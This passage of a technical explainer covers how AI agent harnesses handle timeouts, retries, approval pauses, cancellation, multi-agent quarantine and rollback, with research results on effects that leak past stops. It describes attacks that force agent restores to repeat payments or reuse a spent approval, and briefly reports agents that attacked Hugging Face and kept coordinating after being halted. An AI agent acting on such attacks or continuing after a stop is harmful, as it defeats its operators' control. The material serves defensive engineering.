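Many tools accept no key. An ordinary mail server will deliver the same message as often as a program submits it. The harness can keep a list of what it has sent, but if the connection drops after it submits an email, it can't tell from the list whether the server accepted it. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, put keys and a list like this in a layer between the agent and its tools. They claim protection against duplicates only within one running program, and don't claim that effects happen exactly once across several machines. In their tests with injected faults, retrying with keys dealt with duplicate deliveries. Failures after a tool had acted but before it replied were harder to handle. Their fuller system, which also groups related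 effects and undoes some of them, helped most with those failures.

### One budget for every attempt

A timeout for each call does not by itself limit the plan. Two hundred refunds with ten seconds each could take over 33 minutes, and retries add to that. The harness can enforce a deadline with a simple rule:

*longest wait for this call = the smaller of its own timeout and the time left before the deadline*

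A refund that starts at 14:12 may take its full ten seconds, but one that starts four seconds before the 14:20 deadline gets only four. If refunds often take three seconds, the harness would do better not to start the late one, because cutting it off would leave another unknown outcome. The harness also needs to reserve some time to write its final records.

If the agent hands the emails to a helper at 14:12, the helper should get the remaining eight minutes instead of a new 20. Some versions of gRPC pass the remaining time along automatically. In the documentation's example, a request must finish in two seconds, the first server uses half a second, and the second server receives a timeout of 1.5 seconds. gRPC sends the time left instead of the deadline's clock time because the two machines' clocks may differ.

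Retries are where budgets most often go wrong, because several layers of software may retry the same failure without knowing about each other. Suppose the payment company is down and each layer makes three attempts:

- The code library inside the refund tool sends each request up to three times.
- The harness runs a failed tool up to three times.
- The model, seeing an error, asks for the refund three times.

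That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests for one refund. At ten seconds each, they take 270 seconds, or four and a half minutes, even without pauses between attempts. For 200 orders handled one after another, the total is 15 hours. If the company is paying the refunds but its replies are getting lost, one buyer could receive 27 refunds worth $1,350, unless a key or the company's own rules prevent it. If the company is slow because it has too much traffic, its customers are now sending it up to 27 times as many requests.

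Joshi found two layers of this kind in Crewroom. When a test simulated a permanently overloaded model provider, the harness sent 18 requests, three in each of six rounds. Its display restarted the count each round, and its log recorded that it had given up "after 3 attempts". The run ended after about 260 seconds because the number of rounds was limited. However, the waiting message had shown a separate ten-minute deadline as the time when retries would stop, which was five to six minutes too late. When two limits apply, the harness should show the one that will be reached first.

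To fix this, one layer handles all retries within one stored budget, and the refund tool's library makes none.

```
plan_deadline = now + 20 minutes         # set once, when the run starts

function refund(order):
    if stop_flag or now >= plan_deadline: return "not run"
    if order has no key:
        order.key = new random key
        order.give_up_at = now + 30 seconds    # covers all attempts
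        save order
    end = min(order.give_up_at, plan_deadline)
    while now < end and not stop_flag:
        reply = send_refund(order, order.key,
                            wait at most min(10 seconds, end - now))
        if reply is a success or a permanent error: return reply
        pause                            # longer after each failure
    return "outcome unknown, check before repeating"
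```

Each order now gets at most three full attempts. If the model retries an order after its 30 seconds are over, the function sends nothing because that order's budget is used up. If the payment company were down, the harness would get through 40 orders before the 20-minute deadline and send at most 120 requests. Without the shared budget, 40 orders could cause 1,080 requests.

Joshi's harness never retries after a permanent error, which is one that another attempt won't fix, such as a wrong password or a malformed request. After a temporary failure, it waits about half a second at first and up to about 32 seconds on later retries. The waits vary randomly so that many clients don't all retry at the same moment. gRPC also recommends growing waits when a service is unavailable, but adds that repeating an operation isn't always safe unless it is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has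 the same result as doing it once.

Workflow systems, which run long sequences of tasks and restart the failed ones, draw the same distinction between one attempt and all attempts. Temporal's *Detecting Activity failures* describes one limit for each attempt at a task and another for the task as a whole. The second limit is infinite by default. In Cadence, a similar system, the danger is setting a task's timeout too close to the whole workflow's, because a slow first attempt can then use up all the workflow's time. Cadence's *Timeout risks* explains that if a task's timeout exceeds the workflow's, the server silently lowers it to match.

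### Choosing the length

gRPC suggests starting from an educated guess about network and server speed, then checking it by load testing. For an existing tool, the harness's log is a better start. Suppose the promoter's programmer looks at past refunds and finds that 90% finished within 1.5 seconds, 99% within 3 seconds and 99.9% within 8 seconds. The table shows what different timeouts would mean for 200 refunds sent one at a time, without retries.

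| Timeout | Refunds with an unknown outcome on a normal day | Time to try all 200 if the payment company is down |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | about 20 | 5 minutes |
| 3 seconds | about 2 | 10 minutes |
| 8 seconds | one in every five runs | 27 minutes |
| 60 seconds | almost none | 3 hours 20 minutes |

If a timeout is too short, the harness gives up on refunds that were proceeding normally and doesn't know their outcome. Google Cloud's advice on its Spanner database gives the example of a one-second deadline for an operation that takes two seconds. Retrying will never return a result, and the abandoned attempts add load to the database. With refunds it would be worse, because the company might complete every attempt that the harness had given up on.

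A timeout that is too long mostly wastes time, and the harness can avoid most of that waste by ending the run after three timeouts in a row. Even with the 60-second limit, it then waits only three minutes when the company is down. It therefore makes sense to give calls with side effects a generous timeout, since a person can take longer to sort out one doubtful refund than the harness would have waited. Temporal even advises making the limit for one attempt longer than the task could ever take. Calls that only read data can have shorter limits, because repeating them changes nothing.

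Timeouts are harder to set for the shell, because one command may list a folder in milliseconds and the next may run a test suite for 20 minutes. Joshi describes a solution in which the harness moves a command to the background when it passes its timeout, then tells the model about the move and, later, when the command ends. No work is lost, but the harness must keep a list of these commands so that a stop signal or the plan's deadline can still end them.

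### Heartbeats for long jobs

Suppose the refund tool takes the whole list of orders in one call and refunds two buyers a second, so it needs 100 seconds. The programmer sets a three-minute timeout. If the tool crashes after five seconds, the harness will wait almost three more minutes before it reacts.

A heartbeat lets the harness detect a failed tool sooner. The tool sends short messages as it works, and the harness treats it as failed if no message arrives for, say, ten seconds. The code that does the refunds should send these messages, because a separate timer could keep sending them while the refunds were stuck. For this reason, Temporal recommends heartbeats for tasks that can report definite progress.

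In Temporal, a heartbeat can include a note of the task's progress, such as "120 orders done", and the next attempt can start from there. A task also learns through its heartbeats that someone has cancelled it. According to Temporal's documentation, tasks without heartbeats can't receive a cancellation.

The note may be out of date, though, because Temporal passes on only some of the heartbeats to save network traffic. With a ten-second limit, it sends one every eight seconds, so if the machine crashes just before the next one is due, the note can be 16 refunds behind. The next attempt would pay those 16 buyers again, $800 in all, if the requests had no idempotency keys.

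A tool may still be running after its heartbeats stop arriving, because its machine may have lost its connection to Temporal but not to the payment company. Temporal then schedules a second attempt while the first is still paying buyers, and both work through the same orders. Temporal discards the late result of the first attempt, but this doesn't recover any money. In several programming languages, Temporal's software on the worker machine detects the timeout on its own and cancels the task about five seconds later. This shortens the overlap but doesn't eliminate it, so the documentation tells developers to make tasks idempotent.

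### When the model provider goes silent

The harness also has to wait for the model. A model may reason silently for minutes before its reply starts, and during that time it looks the same as a provider that has failed. Some harnesses treat about 30 seconds of silence as a failure, which Joshi considers suitable only for models that don't reason silently. Joshi suggests setting one limit for the time before the reply starts and another for gaps within it, with longer values for slow models, and counting the provider's heartbeats as evidence that the connection is still alive. With this approach, a dead connection may go unnoticed for three to five minutes.

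The whole episode should have a deadline in addition to these limits. Crewroom starts counting at the first failure and stops when an answer arrives. It allows about ten minutes if a person is watching and an hour or more if nobody is. A harness can have a deadline in one mode but not in another. In tests of its normal mode, Crewroom waited correctly through a 30-second delay and a 60-second gap. In its one-shot mode, with a provider that never answered, it displayed nothing for the first 300 seconds and still hadn't given up after 1,000, when Joshi ended the test.

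Repeating a model request is safer than repeating a refund, since a request for text normally changes nothing outside the conversation. But repeating it is riskier if the reply broke off after the harness had begun to run its tool calls. If the harness has already refunded order 117 and the repeated reply asks for the same refund, it may pay twice. Under Joshi's rule, only read-only tool calls may start before the reply is complete.

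### What a time limit bounds

A time limit on a plan limits the number of its effects only if the harness also controls their rate. If the harness caps email at two a second, a 20-minute deadline lets the agent send at most about 2,400. This helps when an agent is stuck in a loop, emailing the same 200 buyers repeatedly. It does little when the agent picks the wrong concert. Refunding the wrong 200 people takes as long as refunding the right ones, so any deadline long enough for the correct refunds also allows the mistaken ones.

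The size of a single effect doesn't depend on time. A $5,000 refund takes no longer than a $50 one. Also, a call that starts just before the deadline may take effect after it.

### Caps on steps and spending

A fast agent can do a lot before it runs out of time, so harnesses usually count other things as well. A step cap ends the run after a set number of model requests, about 100 in Crewroom. In the same log of one person's use where Joshi counted 320 completed turns, the cap ended three turns and a separate guard against repeated calls ended one more. The cap works only if every path through the loop adds to the count. Joshi warns that an agent never reaches the cap on a path that skips the count, such as one that continues after an interrupted reply.

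Capping the number of steps is a poor way to limit harm, since one step of the concert run issues 200 refunds and a hundred such steps would issue 20,000. The promoter's rule of ten refunds before review limits the damage directly because it counts refunds.

A spending cap limits what the run costs in model use. An agent with a $5 cap can still refund $10,000, because refunds don't appear on the model provider's bill. The cap is still useful against loops, including retries, which cost money even when they achieve nothing. For it to work, the harness has to count every request the provider bills, including failed attempts and helper agents' requests. Joshi also prevents a capped run from starting if the model's price is unknown, because a harness that recorded the price as zero would never reach the cap. A run can slightly exceed even a correct cap, because the harness gets the exact cost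 of a request only after the reply arrives, and Crewroom's tests accept a run that stops at its cap or just after it. Joshi found that background requests that check commands or maintain the agent's memory did not appear in any task's cost.

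## Effects that land after a stop

Suppose the promoter cancels the concert run while the email tool is connecting to the mail server. Her screen shows "cancelled", but the email goes out two seconds later. This is a late effect, a side effect that happens after the harness has reported the work as cancelled or timed out. Researchers call it an orphan if it follows a cancellation and a zombie if it follows a timeout.

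A pause for approval can fail in similar ways. Another action may go ahead while the person is deciding, or an action that finished before the pause may happen again when the run resumes. In July 2026 Khan tested six agent frameworks for these failures and found at least two kinds in each.

### Four clauses and a test for each

Khan states what an operator would expect of a stop in four clauses:

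- **Approval.** While a run waits for a person's decision, none of the effects under the operator's control happen.
- **Rejection.** An effect that the person rejects never happens.
- **Resumption.** When the run resumes, each intended effect happens at most once.
- **Cancellation or timeout.** Once the caller has learned of the stop, no further effect of the run lands.

In all four clauses, an effect happens when it passes its commit point.

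No framework promises all of this in writing. Khan infers it from the controls' names and documentation. According to LangGraph's documentation, for example, a developer can "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input", which sounds like a pause of the whole workflow. Khan calls the results a mismatch between what operators expect and what they get, and leaves the maintainers to say which results are bugs.

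The tests are small programs without a language model. Ordinary functions stand in for the agent's actions, and each side effect adds a line to a log, which shows when and how often it happened. Khan decided what would count as a violation before running each test. Every result was the same in at least three separate computing environments.

Several frameworks run synchronous tools on a worker thread, a separate line of execution inside the same program, so a slow tool doesn't hold up the rest. The table shows where this matters.

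| Framework | Does a parallel action run during an approval pause? | Does a finished action repeat on resuming? | Does an action land after a cancellation? | Does an action land after a timeout? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | On a worker thread, yes. In an asynchronous tool, no. | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Yes | No | On a worker thread, yes. | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | No | On a worker thread, yes. In an asynchronous tool, no. | Yes |
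| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | On a worker thread, yes. In an asynchronous tool, no. | No. Synchronous tools can't have a timeout. |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | It has no approval before an action. | Not tested | Yes | The action lands first, and then the error appears. |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes, even in an asynchronous tool | Yes |

### A refusal that comes too late

Every framework that can pause an action to ask for approval let a parallel action run during the pause. Khan ranks this as the most serious failure because it defeats the purpose of asking for approval.

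In the concert run, suppose the programmer has made refunds wait for the promoter's approval. The agent has read Saturday's orders by mistake and plans the refunds and emails together.

1. The harness starts two branches at the same time, one for the refunds and one for the emails.
2. The refund branch reaches the approval question and stops.
3. The email branch has no question of its own. It runs to the end and tells 200 people that Saturday's concert is off.
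4. The framework returns control to the program around it, which shows the promoter the question "Refund 200 buyers?"
5. She notices the wrong date and refuses. No refund goes out, but the 200 emails already have.

When LangGraph asks a person to approve an action, answering faster can't stop another action running in parallel, because LangGraph finishes the current scheduling round of parallel branches before anyone can answer. Khan tried pauses of five lengths from zero to two seconds, and the parallel action went through in all 20 runs at each length. In a demonstration with a real web request, the request reached its destination half a second before a scripted refusal.

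Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows to find out which actions leak. Each had three to eight parts, including one approval question and one to three actions with side effects.

| Position of the action | Ran during the pause |
|---|---|
| On a parallel branch, in the same scheduling round as the question | 577 of 577 |
| On a parallel branch, in a later round | 0 of 331 |
| After the question on the same branch | 0 of 363 |

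The pause therefore keeps the next round from starting but does not interrupt the current one. The concert programmer could make the emails wait for the answer by placing them after the refund question on the same branch.

An approval can also fail because a tool call bypasses it. The LangChain library has a feature that asks a person to approve all the tool calls in a model's reply together, and it records a refusal only as a message. Other code can still send a call straight to the part of the harness that runs tools. *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* (2026) tested six workflows with such a route. In three of them, a call ran before the person was asked, and in a fourth, a call ran after the person had refused it. The remedy is to check the person's answer where each call runs.

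A framework can also fail to carry out an action that a person approved. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) tested parallel approvals in Google's Agent Development Kit. In some runs, a person approved two cancellations and the framework carried out only one.

### How often models set off the leak

Actions running in parallel can take effect after a stop, but in many agents actions run in parallel only when the model's reply contains several tool calls.

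Khan gave models ten tasks, each with one consequential tool and two read-only tools, and counted how often a reply called the consequential tool together with a read-only one. GPT-4o did this in 14% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, and DeepSeek V4-flash in none. Llama 3.3 70B did it in 8% of runs overall but in 90% of runs on one clean-up task.

Khan then used LangGraph to run three tasks that had produced the combination, with four models. In 215 of 1,200 runs, an action took effect during the approval pause. Of these runs, 133 used GPT-4o, 56 used Llama, 26 used Claude and none used DeepSeek. This leak occurred every time a model produced the combination. When Khan routed every effect through an external gate called SoundGate, none of the 1,200 runs leaked.

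The 18% rate is weak evidence about ordinary use, because Khan chose tasks that would trigger the fault. Khan's workflow also made the leak look more harmful than it was in the models' replies. The workflow put the approval question on one branch and the consequential action on the other, while the extra calls in the replies were lookups. If a framework attaches the approval to the consequential tool, the refund waits and only the harmless lookups go through.

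Real harm requires two actions with side effects in the same reply. Khan looked for such replies from GPT-4o and Claude in tau-bench, a public benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The models mostly looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. None of the 71 replies that contained a consequential call also contained a lookup. GPT-4o made two or more consequential calls in 9 of its 52 replies with consequential calls, and Claude never did.

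This caution seems to depend on the task. Khan wrote five tasks that each required two separate changes, such as deploying a program and announcing it, and GPT-4o made both changes in a single reply in all 500 runs. In tau-bench, the reference solutions to 39% of the shop tasks and 30% of the airline tasks need at least two changes. The concert job, in which the same buyers need both a refund and an email, resembles Khan's tasks. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

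Khan also searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found 13 direct reports of such failures. Five concern parallel approvals, six concern actions repeated on resuming, and two concern cancellation. None describes an action going through while someone was deciding on another. The lack of reports is weak evidence that this doesn't happen, since an operator who refuses a refund may never check when the email went out.

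### Actions that repeat after a pause

LangGraph divides a workflow into parts called nodes. After a pause, it reruns the interrupted node from the beginning rather than continuing from the line where it stopped.

Suppose a LangGraph node emails the buyers that a refund is coming and then asks the promoter to approve the refunds. When she approves, the node starts again and emails each buyer a second time. LangGraph's documentation describes this behaviour. In all 1,000 of Khan's random workflows, the node that asked the question ran again after the answer, while completed actions in other nodes ran only once. A programmer can avoid the repeat by putting the question in its own node.

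LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK save finished work and do not repeat it after a pause. *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* shows the difference this makes in a coding task. An agent had edited a configuration file before a pause, and resuming repeated the edit whether the person approved or refused the next action. After an approval, the duplicate edit kept the project from compiling. When each tool call instead ran as a separate task with its own saved result, the edit happened once and the project passed all 390 tests.

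A crash can also make a finished action run again. Khan reported a fault in LangGraph's strictest saving mode, in which the record of a finished task and the checkpoint that follows it may reach the disk in either order. If the program crashes between the two writes, it repeats the action on one machine but not on another, even when the crash comes at the same point. Several other developers reproduced the duplicate action. Idempotency keys would make these repeats harmless for tools that accept them.

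### Calls that outlive a cancellation or timeout

When a developer cancels a run, the cancellation stops the code waiting for a worker thread but not the thread itself. The waiting code reports "cancelled", while the thread keeps running and can still send an email. All five Python frameworks behaved this way. An asynchronous tool stopped cleanly in the three Python frameworks where Khan tested one, but not in LangGraph.js, because JavaScript has no way to interrupt an asynchronous operation from outside. Moving an asynchronous tool from Python to JavaScript can therefore break cancellation even if the tool's logic stays the same.

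The frameworks differ more on timeouts. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no time limit for a whole run in the versions tested. Khan set one in the surrounding program, but the effect landed after it expired. CrewAI keeps the caller waiting past the deadline, lets the action land and then reports a timeout. The OpenAI Agents SDK immediately raises an error if a developer tries to set a timeout on a synchronous tool, which is inconvenient but better than accepting a limit that doesn't work.

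A natural response to these failures is to run the agent on a workflow system such as Temporal, which records every finished task. Khan put Temporal through the same four tests. It solved the problem of repeats. A finished action did not run again, even after Khan shut down the worker program and a new one rebuilt the run from its history. The other three failures remained. A parallel action ran while the workflow waited for approval, and a task without heartbeats finished after the caller had seen the cancellation, as did a task that had passed its time limit. With heartbeats, the cancelled task stopped in time. Khan doesn't count the parallel action as a mismatch, because Temporal's documentation never suggests that waiting in one branch pauses the others.

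### Three ways out

Khan argues that the designer of a framework has only three options if its branches run in parallel and an approval pauses only its own branch. When the refund question is open and the email is ready to go, the designer can let the email go out before a decision. The framework's own schedule can hold the email instead, but then it must also hold every other effect until the question is answered. The third option is for a component outside the schedule to hold the email and release it after a decision.

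The designer must therefore run effects one at a time, accept leaks, or pass every effect through a gate. The framework could contain this gate, but Khan prefers to put it outside, where it keeps working when a developer changes or updates the framework.

At two a second, the concert refunds take 100 seconds and the emails another 100, so running effects one at a time adds less than two minutes. The agent supplied with tau-bench does something similar by dropping every tool call in a reply except the first. A gate is more useful when many independent branches are running and one unanswered question would hold up all of them.

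### How SoundGate works

SoundGate is a small program that runs separately from the framework. Before a tool does anything with an outside effect, it sends SoundGate the run's name, an idempotency key for the effect, and a mark for whether the effect needs approval. The tool acts only if SoundGate returns "release".

```
function submit(run, key, needs_approval):
    if run is in cancelled_runs:       return "refused: cancelled"
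    if (run, key) is in released:      return "refused: duplicate"
    if (run, key) is in rejected:      return "refused: rejected"
    if needs_approval:
        add (run, key) to held
        return "held"
    add (run, key) to released
    return "release"
```

When the promoter approves a held effect, SoundGate moves it to the released list. When she refuses it, SoundGate moves it to the rejected list, and any later attempt fails. Cancelling the run puts it on the cancelled list and drops everything held for it.

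If a worker thread in the concert run survives a cancellation and tries to send its email, it gets "refused: cancelled". A node that restarts after a pause gets "refused: duplicate" for the emails it has already sent. The cancellation check comes first, so approving a refund after the run has ended does nothing.

SoundGate holds an effect only if the request marks it as needing approval, and it doesn't check whether the run is paused. The programmer therefore has to mark the emails as well as the refunds, or SoundGate will release the emails while the promoter is still reading the refund question.

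The duplicate check can also block an effect that never happened. SoundGate records an effect as released before the tool carries it out. If the tool crashes in between, SoundGate treats its next attempt as a duplicate, and the buyer never gets the email. SoundGate also can't recall an effect after releasing it.

Khan connected SoundGate to all six frameworks, and it blocked every failure the earlier tests had found. To check that it doesn't interfere with legitimate work, Khan ran 20 tau-bench conversations with immediate approval. SoundGate released all 20 changes the agent submitted, adding about a thousandth of a second to each. Twenty conversations are too few to show whether a gate affects how well an agent does its job.

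Khan also proved that a model of SoundGate's logic never releases an effect twice and never releases a rejected one. The evidence that the actual program matches the model is weaker, since it comes from tests, in which the two agreed on all 12 million operations. Earlier rounds of this testing found a fault that could release the same effect twice.

### The condition that nothing bypasses the gate

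SoundGate's guarantee covers only the effects that tools submit to it. If the programmer adds it to the refund and email tools but forgets the one that deletes files, the deletion goes ahead without a check. Connecting a tool takes 22 lines of Python, but finding every tool that needs it in a large program is harder.

Khan offers several ways to catch omissions. One is a program that scans the source code for tools that act without going through SoundGate. It can miss calls that the software builds while running and calls inside other companies' libraries. A stronger method uses Linux to block a tool's network connections to anything except SoundGate. A forgotten tool then fails with a network error the first time it runs, so somebody notices the omission before it does any harm. Network rules don't cover files or messages between programs on the same machine, so Khan added a second set of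 Linux restrictions, which blocked all three of the other routes tested.

SoundGate can also fail. A tool that can't reach it must refuse to act, so a crash blocks valid refunds as well as mistakes. Khan accepts this for actions that nobody can reverse.

### Stopping several agents

*Multi-Agent Computer Use* (Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried, 2026) describes a system in which a manager model divides a task among helper agents, each on its own virtual machine, and can cancel a helper that is still running. The manager also passes files and findings from finished helpers to later ones. Cancelling one helper leaves the others' machines untouched, but it doesn't take back anything they have already received.

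Suppose one agent in the concert run reads the orders and mistakenly gives Saturday's list to a refund agent and an email agent. If the promoter stops only the first agent, the other two keep working from the wrong list while staying within their permissions. If she stops all her agents, she also interrupts the one selling tickets for another show. In the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, halting the experiments did not end the agents' coordination.

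Zhan and colleagues measured the problem in a simplified smart home. A planning agent writes a schedule once, at the start. An assistant reads the schedule, answers users and sometimes switches a desk lamp on or off, and it keeps its memory between conversations. A third agent controls two other devices without reading the schedule. The researchers put an error in the schedule and raised an alarm 15 seconds after the assistant started work. The table gives averages over five runs.

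| Response to the late alarm | Faulty lamp commands after it | Answers based on the bad schedule | Commands from the unaffected agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the faulty schedule at its source | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the planner's whole team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block every device command | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| AIRLOCK: full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| AIRLOCK: cheaper cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

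Blocking the source was no better than doing nothing, because the assistant already had the schedule in its memory. When the alarm came before the assistant first read the schedule, blocking the source prevented every faulty lamp command and kept all 45 answers correct.

Cancelling calls that were already waiting would not have helped much either. In seven other test workflows, 76 harmful effects were still preventable when a late alarm came, but the agents had issued the call for only one of them. The other 75 would come from work that had not yet begun.

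### Quarantine and the cheaper cut

Zhan and colleagues' AIRLOCK system records which agents have read each output. When an alarm identifies a faulty output, AIRLOCK uses this record to find every agent that has read it, and every agent that has read what those agents produced.

Full quarantine then pauses all of these agents, withdraws their permission to take external actions, and holds all their output. In the concert run, it would pause the refund and email agents and leave the ticket seller alone.

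AIRLOCK maps the routes by which the bad data could still lead to an action on a protected device. It can close some of these routes with measures such as pausing an agent, withdrawing one permission or holding one message. Each measure has an estimate of how much healthy work it would stop, and AIRLOCK looks for the set that closes every route with the lowest total estimate. In the smart home, it withdrew only the assistant's permission to operate the lamp.

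A switch is useful only if it works in time, so AIRLOCK counts one only when this holds:

*time now + planning time + delay in reaching the machine < earliest time the action could take effect*

The researchers allowed 50 milliseconds for planning and usually 400 for the delay. Since these are estimates, AIRLOCK can hold more than it needs to, wait until every machine involved has confirmed, and then release the surplus. In the main tests, half of the runs reached a confirmed stop within 0.18 seconds. When the researchers slowed the control messages to four seconds, a version that ignored deadlines let a harmful effect through in 1 of 12 runs, and the full version let none through.

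The smart-home table also shows the drawback of protecting only some actions. The researchers had listed lamp commands as protected but not answers to users, so the assistant kept giving people wrong information. A promoter who protected refunds but not emails would have the same problem with emails.

Quarantine and simply stopping the team gave the same results in the smart home, so those results are no reason to prefer quarantine. The two differ once the error crosses from one team to another, as it often did in the main comparison of 54 runs.

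| Response | Runs with no harmful effect after the alarm | Typical share of healthy work kept |
|---|---|---|
| Block the faulty output | 3 of 54 | 100% |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 15 of 54 | 99% |
| Stop everything downstream | 54 of 54 | 38% |
| Full quarantine | 54 of 54 | 83% |
| Cheaper cut | 54 of 54 | 100% |

In these workflows, the cheaper cut kept on average only about four percentage points more work than quarantine, a difference that could be due to chance, and it needed twice as many control messages. It did clearly better when affected agents kept starting new tasks, keeping all of the healthy work while quarantine kept 54%. Quarantine is therefore a sensible default for an ordinary set of agents.

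The stop commands in existing products did worse. In 42 runs with a faulty output, cancelling the faulty agent through the A2A protocol prevented further harm in 12. Cancelling every agent prevented it in all 42 but kept none of the work in progress. Returning LangGraph to a checkpoint from before the fault also prevented harm, but it repeated 25 external actions.

Most of these tests used scripted workers instead of language models. Zhan and colleagues also ran 161 tests in which real models prepared meeting rooms with physical lamps. The models acted on every corrupted calendar booking they read. With either form of AIRLOCK, no wrong command took effect after the alarm. When the corrupted booking reached the planning agent, quarantine left all six of the users' questions unanswered, while the lighter cut let the assistant answer five of them correctly.

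All of this depends on an alarm that identifies the true source of the error. When the researchers reported only a symptom, AIRLOCK ranked the agent showing the symptom as the first suspect and the real source as the second in all 36 tests. Acting on the first suspect was enough in some workflows. In the workflow where the error had started in the main plan, all nine runs had further harm because other branches had read the same plan.

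Scale is also a problem. With 63 agents, the records of which agent had read what reached the central program up to 116 seconds late, and 21 of 22 runs had harmful effects after the alarm. In these runs, AIRLOCK never reported the fault as contained and released no holds early, but it couldn't stop an action whose history it had not yet received.

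## Undo by restoring saved state

If the agent has mistakenly marked Saturday's 200 orders as cancelled, stopping it doesn't reinstate them. The most direct way to reinstate them is to restore a copy of the earlier state, which works only if someone saved one before the change.

### What to save, and when

| Method | What it saves | When it has to start | How restoring works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
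| Database transaction | The old values of the rows that a command changes | Before the command | The database discards the change. | Other programs may have to wait for the same rows. |
| Snapshot | A whole database or disk at one moment | Before step 2 | Everything returns to that moment, for every concert. | Storage, and often downtime during the restore |
| Version control, such as Git | Each version of a file that someone commits | Before step 5 | Git copies the chosen version back. | Storage for every version |
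| Copy-on-write workspace | The original, while the agent changes a copy | Before the run | The harness throws the copy away. | Merging the copy with the original if others have changed it |

A transaction uses the fewest resources of these methods, but it can stay open only briefly. The harness opens one, marks the orders cancelled in the database, and checks which concert the changed rows belong to. If they belong to Saturday's concert, it sends ROLLBACK, and the database discards the change before anyone else sees it. The harness can't keep the transaction open for an hour while the promoter thinks, because her box office may need the same rows. Once the transaction commits, ROLLBACK can no longer undo the change.

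An agent may be unable to roll back a change because its tool has already committed it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested a tool that lets agents change databases in SQLite, a small database system that runs inside other programs. The tool committed each update before returning, so there was no open transaction for a later ROLLBACK to undo. Any check on whether to keep a change therefore belongs inside the tool, after the change and before the commit.

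A snapshot lasts longer. Railway keeps daily snapshots for six days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months, and charges only for the data unique to each. Hosting companies often make snapshots by copy-on-write, in which a new snapshot shares all its data with the live disk and the system stores a separate copy of a block only when it changes. If the latest snapshot dates from midnight and the concert run starts at 14:00, restoring it loses 14 hours of ticket sales, so the harness should take a fresh one just before the run.

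A database can also archive a log of every change, which lets a person restore it to a chosen second. According to Railway's *Point in time recovery*, a restored MySQL database holds the state at the start of that second. If step 2 ran at 14:01:10, the promoter picks that time and gets the orders as they were just before the step. Railway keeps this archive for seven days, so she has that long to notice the mistake.

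Restoring a database can interrupt everyone who uses it. DigitalOcean's *How to Restore Weaviate Clusters from Backups* warns that restoring overwrites the current contents and that the database can't handle queries until the restore finishes.

Git can restore only committed versions of the event's 30 files. If the promoter keeps her posters in Git but never added the supplier contracts, deleting the folder destroys the contracts. A copy-on-write workspace protects every file in it. The agent deletes the folder in its own copy, and the promoter either accepts the result or discards the copy. The workspace doesn't hold back the emails, so discarding the copy can't unsend them.

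### Rewinding the conversation and restoring the world

"Rollback" can mean returning the agent's conversation to an earlier point, so the model no longer receives what came after it, or returning databases and files to an earlier point. Software that does the first doesn't necessarily do the second. Google's *Rewind sessions for agents* explains that a rewind in its Agent Development Kit restores the data stored with the session and stops the model from receiving the later requests. The developer has to restore any outside system that a tool has changed.

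Suppose the harness crashes after the agent has picked the right concert, marked the orders cancelled and refunded 60 of the 200 buyers. The table covers the case where neither an idempotency key nor the payment company's rules block a second refund.

| What someone restores | What the agent does next | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation, to the end of step 2 | It refunds all 200 buyers. | 60 buyers get $100 each, and the promoter overpays $3,000. |
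| The database, to before step 2 | It continues with refund 61, since its conversation still lists the orders as cancelled. | The buyers have their money and tickets that still work. |
| Both, to before step 2 | It marks the orders cancelled and refunds all 200 buyers. | The database is right, but 60 buyers get $100 each. |

Restoring both doesn't prevent the overpayment, because the payment company's records were never in the snapshot.

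### Payments that repeat after a restore

Developers usually guard against repeated payments with idempotency keys, but a restored agent may create a new key. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that generates a random reference number, sends $500 to Bob and then asks Bob's own service to confirm receipt. The service returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The framework restores the agent to a checkpoint before the transfer, and the agent generates a different reference number. The bank treats the request as a new transaction and pays Bob another $500. Bob can cause the crash on purpose, as often as he likes, and each payment looks legitimate in the bank's records.

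The researchers tested this with Anthropic's Claude Code running the open model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. All 10 runs with a restore produced a duplicate payment, compared with none of the 10 runs without one. This result follows almost directly from the setup, since a new random number will differ from the old one. But rounding in the hardware can also make a model word an ordinary request differently the second time, even at the setting meant to make its output repeatable.

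The harness can avoid this by creating a key and saving it beside the order, but restoring the ticket database itself to 14:00 erases the keys of every refund made since then. The log of outside effects should therefore be stored separately and never rolled back.

A restore can also bring back a permission that the agent has already used. Suppose the promoter gives the agent a single-use approval to delete Friday's folder, and it does. An employee then rewinds the conversation to just after the promoter's approval and tells the agent to delete Saturday's folder. The restored agent has the approval but no record of using it. In Zheng and colleagues' version of this attack, a server that checked only the approval's signature accepted it again in both trials, while a server that kept a list of used approvals rejected every reuse.

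Their proposed defence, also called ACRFence, sits between the agent and its tools and logs each irreversible call. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log. If the call means the same as an earlier one, ACRFence returns the stored reply without running the call again. If the recipient or another important detail differs, it blocks the call until someone confirms that the agent is starting a new line of work. It also warns the agent if the agent is about to reuse a spent approval. Zheng and colleagues haven't built or tested this, and they note that the comparing model can make mistakes, such as treating refunds for two orders by the same buyer as a repeat.

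The researchers also collected users' and developers' reports about 12 agent frameworks. They found complaints about repeated or leftover effects in every one, including a CrewAI workflow that sent its emails again, and none ensured that a tool call takes effect exactly once. Crab, a system that saves and restores the isolated environments in which agents run, tackles this problem. According to *Resume Means Resume* (2026), Crab gives a restored agent stored replies so that it doesn't repeat completed actions.

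### What the agent should remember

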